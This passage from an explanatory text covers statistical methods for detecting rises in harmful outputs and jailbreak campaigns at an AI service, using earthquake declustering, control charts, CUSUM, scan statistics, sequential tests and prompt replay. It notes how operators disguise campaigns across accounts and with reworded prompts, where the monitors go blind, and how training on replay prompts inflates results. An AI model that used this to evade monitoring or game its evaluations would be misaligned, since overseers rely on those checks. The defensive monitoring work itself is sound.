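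The choice of rule matters. Mizrahi, Nandan and Wiemer (2020), in *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks*, applied several common declustering methods to the same Californian earthquake catalogue. The method that removed the fewest events gave a rate of main earthquakes 6.1 times as high as the method that removed the most.

The choice can also decide whether the remaining events look like a Poisson process. Shcherbakov and Kothari (2025), in *Earthquake Declustering Using Supervised Machine Learning*, tested this by dividing the record into $K$ equal periods with $N_k$ events each and calculating

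$$\chi^2 = 4\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Y_k - \bar{Y}\right)^2, \qquad Y_k = \sqrt{N_k + \tfrac{3}{8}}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the $Y_k$. A large value means that the counts vary too much.

| Method | Accuracy on simulated Californian earthquakes | p-value, Southern California | p-value, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 83.8% | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| Probabilities from a model of aftershocks | 91.3% | 0.701 | 0.028 |
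| Machine learning | 94.0% | 0.561 | 0.040 |

At the usual 5% level, the Californian events left by the first method fail the test, while those left by the other two pass. All three sets pass a second test. In Italy, none of the methods left a series that looked Poisson. The simulated earthquakes came from the same aftershock model that the last two methods use, so the accuracy figures somewhat favour those methods.

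A grouping rule can pass a Poisson test without grouping reports correctly. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that a rule could do well on the test alone by removing too many events. At the example service, deleting nine in ten reports at random would reduce a D of 4 to 1.3 without identifying any campaigns. Clustered data can also pass if the record is short. *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests* (2012) makes this point about small earthquake catalogues, and it also applies to a month of daily counts, for which the test above would miss a true D of 1.5 about half the time.

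A rule can also find clusters where none exist. *Limits of Declustering Methods for Disentangling Exogenous from Endogenous Events* (2009) generated purely independent events and found that a method using only their times labelled about 23% of them as triggered. A company that grouped reports by time alone could make similar mistakes, so it should also require the reports in a group to share an account or prompt.

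Whether a clustering rule works forwards or backwards in time can affect how many events seem to precede a burst. *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (2026) compared the standard nearest-neighbour rule with a time-reversed one, and the two gave different numbers of small earthquakes before the main one. Simulations suggested that the rule's asymmetry alone could produce the difference. A company studying whether operators test a jailbreak before using it widely could be misled in the same way.

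### One month with two campaigns

Suppose the example service receives 80 million queries a day for 30 days and has about 320 independent background reports a day. On day 8, people copy a jailbreak from a forum and produce 400 more reports. From day 15 through day 24, one operator produces another 40 reports a day. The month's total is about 10,400 reports, or 347 a day.

The analyst uses the month's data to set limits for a plain u-chart, a u′ chart and a background chart that leaves out both campaigns. In this example, $\sigma_Z$ is about 2.3. The last column gives the chance of an alarm on any one day next month if a faulty update raises the background rate by 20%.

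| Chart | Limits (reports a day) | One-day campaign | Ten-day campaign | False alarms expected on the other 19 days | Chance of detecting a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain u-chart | 291 to 403 | Alarm | 13% chance of an alarm | 0.9 | 17% |
| u′ chart | 218 to 475 | Alarm | Almost no chance | Almost none | Almost none |
| Background chart | 266 to 374 | On the campaign list | On the campaign list | 0.05 | 70% |

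The plain chart probably misses the second campaign and gives about one false signal of improvement. The u′ chart avoids that false signal but would be useless for detecting the faulty update. If the grouping is correct, the background chart is as sensitive as it would have been without campaigns.

Two campaigns a month are too few for a useful u-chart. If the service normally has 1.5 campaigns a month, an exact Poisson limit would raise an alarm only at seven or more. The two campaign sizes, both 400, can't follow a Poisson distribution, because each campaign is a single event, however large. It makes more sense for staff to read about each campaign and plot the sizes on a logarithmic scale, adding formal limits only once they have dozens of campaigns.

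The company should also chart the total, because all 800 harmful outputs reached people, whether or not they came from campaigns. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly mention that earthquake hazard estimates can be too low if they ignore damage from aftershocks.

The table assumes that the analyst can link reports to a campaign sooner than is realistic. On the morning of day 15, the operator's first few reports look like background, and the analyst may not connect them until several days later. The analyst therefore has to revise the background chart as links emerge, and today's point is less reliable than last week's.

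### Grouping too little or too much

Suppose the operator in the second campaign used 400 accounts that produced one report each. A rule that groups reports only by account would find no group, so the reports would stay in the background and raise its average to 333 a day and its upper limit to 388. The chance of detecting a 20% rise on any one day would fall from 70% to 41%. The network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic found shows that operators can work on this scale.

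Shared payment details, synchronised timing or similar prompts might still connect the accounts. An operator can disguise these too, for instance by having a language model reword every prompt. Looser rules for linking accounts would catch more disguised campaigns but would also group unrelated users, such as students who share a university's network.

If a loose rule removed 23% of the background reports every day, the chart's chance of detecting the 20% rise would fall to about 55%. Detection suffers more when the rule mistakes a fault for a campaign. Suppose a bad update causes 64 extra reports a day, mostly wrong answers to the same kind of medical question. If the rule groups 50 of them as a campaign because the outputs are so similar, the background rises only to 334 and the chance of an alarm is 1.7%.

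Linking reports by their prompts rather than their outputs reduces this risk, because a fault can make the model give similar answers to very different requests. Some risk remains, since thousands of unconnected people may ask the same question after a news story. Before treating a large group of reports as a campaign, staff should check whether the reports share anything besides the topic.

The choice of which report to keep from each group can also distort the results. Earthquake catalogues usually keep the largest event in a cluster. Mizrahi and colleagues found that this made large earthquakes look relatively more common, even in simulated catalogues where main earthquakes and aftershocks had the same distribution of sizes. If a company kept the most severe report from each group, its background would look more severe than it was. Keeping the first report, or a random one, would avoid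 most of this distortion.

### Baselines that resist outliers

A company that can't group its reports reliably can at least stop campaigns from distorting the baseline. The median is less sensitive to extreme days than the mean, and the median absolute deviation can replace the standard deviation:

$$\hat{\sigma} = 1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}\left|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)\right|$$

The constant makes the result match the standard deviation when the counts are normally distributed. In the example month, the median is about 332 reports, against a mean of 347, and $\hat{\sigma}$ is about 29, against 43 from the u′ method. The one-day campaign hardly affects the median or $\hat{\sigma}$, but the ten-day campaign affects both because it covers a third of the month. The method assumes that most days are free of campaigns, and it works best when nearly all are.

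A moving baseline needs a gap before the current period, or a campaign will raise the average that the analyst compares it with. *FluBreaks*, a system for detecting flu epidemics from internet searches, used the previous seven weeks as its baseline but left out the most recent one. A daily chart of harmful outputs would need a gap longer than the usual campaign.

### Rare events, slow drift and bursts

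For a very rare category, an analyst can chart the number of queries between reports instead of the number of reports per day. If reports follow a Poisson process and the average gap is $\theta$ queries, the gaps follow an exponential distribution. An unusually short gap raises an alarm when it is below

$$L = -\theta\ln(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm per gap. Fang, Khoo and Lee (2013), in *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, also describe a version that adds up several gaps before plotting a point, which makes it more sensitive.

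Suppose a category produces one report every ten days, or every 800 million queries. If each chart is set to give about one false alarm a year, the single-gap chart raises an alarm when two reports are less than 22 million queries apart, and the three-gap chart does so when three further reports arrive within about 800 million queries. If the rate rose fivefold, the single-gap chart would take about 16 days to detect it and the three-gap chart about seven. Such charts avoid an arbitrary cut-off at midnight or the end of the month, an advantage that *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* found useful for hospital data. But one person who gets two harmful outputs in an evening will trigger the single-gap chart, so the charts should count groups of related reports rather than individual reports.

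A slow drift in the background rate calls for a CUSUM chart. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the version for Poisson counts. If $Y_t$ is the count on day $t$, the running sum is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + Y_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the usual daily count and $\lambda_1$ is the higher count that the company wants to detect. For a rise from 320 to 338, $k$ is about 329, and a limit of about 75 gives one false alarm a year.

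The formula assumes independent counts, and one campaign can disable the chart. A day with 720 reports adds 391 to the sum, which then falls by only about nine a day and stays above the limit for about five weeks unless someone resets it. Including only background reports in the sum solves this.

Small counts cause a separate problem. Heidema and colleagues simulated charts with average counts between 0.1 and 10 and limits based on an estimated average, and found that false alarms were more frequent than intended in 40% to 60% of cases. Their exact correction widens the limits enough to prevent this with a chosen probability. In a test on chikungunya infections among travellers, a version that also used expert knowledge detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

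To catch short bursts, the analyst can use a scan statistic, which is the largest number of reports in any window of a fixed length, wherever the window starts. If reports arrive at a steady rate $\lambda$ per hour and the window contains $\mu$ on average, the number of false alarms per hour at a limit of $k$ reports is approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{k}\right)\lambda\,\frac{\mu^{k-1}e^{-\mu}}{(k-1)!}$$

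With an average of 13.3 reports an hour, a scan that raises an alarm when any 60-minute window has more reports than a limit of 32 gives about one false alarm a year. An hourly chart with a similar false-alarm rate has a limit of 29. Suppose a jailbreak adds 24 reports between 2.30 and 3.30. The hourly chart splits them across two hours, with 12 in each, so it has about a 45% chance of an alarm. The scan has a chance of over 80%, because one of its windows contains all 24.

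Traffic varies through the day, so the scan window should cover a fixed number of queries rather than a fixed length of time. Unlike the background and CUSUM charts, the scan should include every report, because it is meant to find clusters.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Staff may check a dashboard dozens of times a day, and each look at an ordinary statistical test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good language models and tested 200 times, as results came in, whether some ranked above others. Standard tests with an intended error rate of 5% made a mistake in 30% to 51% of runs. A test designed for repeated checks made one in 1.6% of runs.

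For Poisson counts, Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, derive a test of this kind from the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two rates explain the data. To look for a 20% rise, the analyst calculates

$$M = 1.2^{N} e^{-0.2\Lambda}$$

where $N$ is the number of reports so far and $\Lambda$ is the number expected at the usual rate. If the rate hasn't risen, the chance that $M$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often the analyst looks. The usual rate can vary through the day as long as the analyst knows how.

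With $\alpha$ at 1%, the alarm level is 100. If a new model raises the example service's rate by 20% from release, $M$ has about a 65% chance of being above 100 at the end of the first day. But if the rate rises after 100 normal days, $M$ will have shrunk so much that it takes about another 95 days to recover. The test therefore suits a question with a clear starting point, such as a release. A CUSUM chart avoids the delay by restarting its sum at zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm.

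Lindon and Kallus also compare two streams directly. A large streaming company uses their method to monitor experiments in which some customers get new software and others keep the old version. In one case, new code made playback crash, and the test detected the rise in support calls almost immediately. An AI company could compare two models this way. However, if it assigned whole accounts to each model, one busy account could make the model it was assigned to look worse.

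*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* applies related tests to a single answer or conversation in progress. A second model scores the text for safety at each step. The simplest monitors raise an alarm when the score falls below a fixed threshold, set using labelled examples. The researchers compared these monitors with two versions of *E-valuator* (2025), which accumulates evidence from the whole sequence of scores.

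The simple thresholds did about as well overall and raised their alarms earlier. On math problems, they usually flagged a wrong solution about halfway through. One version of *E-valuator* exceeded its intended false-alarm rate at the 5% and 10% settings when it monitored a small model from Mistral. The guarantee requires the exact probabilities of different scores for good and bad answers, but in practice *E-valuator* has to estimate them.

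All these monitors rely on labelled examples that resemble the conversations they later evaluate. A new jailbreak doesn't resemble those examples. The monitors also evaluate one conversation at a time, so even a perfect monitor wouldn't show whether harmful outputs had become more common across the service.

Dependence between reports undermines the Poisson test more directly, because Lindon and Kallus's proof requires the number of reports in one period to be independent of the number in any other. Suppose every campaign produces exactly $m$ reports at once. The bound on the chance of a false alarm then rises from $\alpha$ to

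$$\alpha^{1/m}$$

With campaigns of five reports, a bound of 1% rises to about 40%, and a test that updates after every report would come fairly close to the higher bound. Counting each campaign once restores the 1% bound if the campaigns are independent and the reports are grouped correctly.

Another option is to include the dependence between counts in the test. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) does this in simulations where each event in one count raises the expected value of the next count by 0.3. The researchers chose that figure, but a company would have to estimate how strongly reports lead to more reports, and a new jailbreak might spread faster than any before it.

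Combining categories is easier. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the average of several measures of evidence like $M$ is valid even if they depend on one another, so a company with 20 categories could average their values and use the same alarm level. Each category's own test must still be valid, so averaging doesn't help with clusters inside a category.

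### Replaying a fixed set of prompts

A company can tell a change in the model from a change in its users by sending its deployed model the same prompts every day, with the same instructions and filters that customers get, and counting the harmful outputs. Users can't affect this count, so if it changes, the cause must be the model, its instructions, the filters or the grader that judges the outputs.

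Suppose the example service replays 1,000 jailbreak prompts ten times each and normally gets 100 harmful outputs from the 10,000 answers. If a faulty update raises the success rate of jailbreaks from 1% to 5%, the replay produces about 500 harmful outputs. If 500 people discover a new jailbreak instead, the replay still produces about 100. The daily chart of reports looks the same in both cases.

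The replay is less useful for detecting small changes. A 20% rise in its count would exceed the three-sigma limit on only about a fifth of days. The company could improve detection by generating more answers, limited only by what it is willing to pay. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes choosing benchmark questions adaptively and stopping once the result is precise enough, which could reduce the cost.

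The company also controls how the replay samples answers, so it can make them independent, as the sequential tests require. For repeated answers to one prompt, *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a margin of error that holds at every sample size $n$ at once, with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

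At 95% confidence, the margin is 5.5 percentage points after 1,000 answers, and reducing it to one point takes about 32,000 answers. This formula gives a wider margin than necessary for rare failures because it allows for any failure rate, including 50%, where the results vary most.

A fixed set of prompts will miss new jailbreaks, as well as faults that affect only long conversations or uploaded files if the set has neither. If engineers train the model or its filters on the same prompts, the replay results will improve without the model becoming safer in general, so the company should keep some prompts hidden from them. Results can also mislead when test conditions differ from real use. OpenAI found that differences between its simulations and the live product caused most of its largest forecasting errors.

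When a new jailbreak appears, the company can add it to the replay and also run it on the previous version of the model. If both versions fail, restoring the previous one won't help. The new prompts should form a separate series, because adding successful jailbreaks to the original set would raise that set's failure rate even if the model hadn't changed.
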